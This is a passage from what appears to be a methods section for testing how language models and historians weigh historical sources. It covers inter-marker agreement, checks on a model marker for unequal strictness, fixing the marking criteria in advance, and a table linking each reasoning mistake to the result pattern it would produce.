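If two markers agree on 85% of answers and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.70. Nokes reports 0.815 for identifying remarks about sources and 0.841 for assigning levels, each from a sample of 75 students. Cowgill and Waring report 0.72 for comments on documents. Ercikan and colleagues report that agreement on historical thinking was mostly between 60% and 70%, but fell to 30% or 40% in a few cases, mostly for judgments that required more interpretation of what a student had said.

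Agreement between markers doesn't prove that they are right. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) points out that agreement measures how well people follow a definition, and that some disagreements reflect defensible interpretations. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) addresses cases where people and models classify historical passages differently. Its solution is to closely reread a sample of the disputed passages, without assuming in advance who is right. If markers disagree about an answer for Port Ansley, a third historian should reread the documents in the same way.

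A language model could help mark the thousands of answers from repeated runs. Gao and colleagues chose their model marker by checking how closely six candidates' marks correlated with historians' marks. But a marker that gave every model's answer one mark too many could still put the answers in almost the right order, and so correlate closely with the historians' marks. Historians should therefore mark a sample of answers from both the models and the historians, and the testers should check whether the model marker is equally strict with both groups. Ortu and colleagues say that a model judge can't fully replace expert historical assessment, so the historians' marks should decide the main result.

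The marking criteria could also favor one group. Gao and colleagues' historians revised many of their criteria after seeing what models wrote. For a direct comparison, historians should try out the criteria on answers from people and models before the test begins, then keep the criteria unchanged.

### What each mistake would look like

Many mistakes should leave a recognizable pattern in the results.

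| Mistake | How it would show |
|---|---|
| Ignoring who wrote a document | The source effect is close to zero |
| Trusting official titles | An official label raises belief even when the official couldn't have known what happened |
| Ignoring motive | The answer is the same whether or not the witness gains by the claim |
| Counting copies as confirmation | The copy effect is large and the independence effect is small |
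| Treating a note about copying as a warning | Adding a copied report makes readers believe the dispatch less than they did without it |
| Using one trust ranking for every question | The question effect is close to zero |
| Always declining to decide, or always choosing | The doubt effect is close to zero |
| Noticing a flaw but not acting on it | Follow-through is low |
| Reaching the right answer for a bad reason | Scores are high for answers and low for reasons |
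| Judging with hindsight | Explanations rely on events that the author couldn't have known about |
| Favoring a position in the input | The answer changes when the documents change order |
| Remembering a published analysis | The model does much better on Lexington than on the new documents |

A source effect near zero could mean that a reader ignored the labels, or that the diary was so convincing that its author hardly mattered. If 98% of readers blame the soldiers even with the weak label, the strong label can raise that figure by at most 2 percentage points. The testers should first try the documents without labels and rewrite any set on which nearly everyone gives the same answer.

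A copy effect above zero isn't always a mistake either, since the London editor may have had some reason to trust the story. If the historians also gave the reprint a little weight, the fair question would be how much more weight the model gave it than they did.
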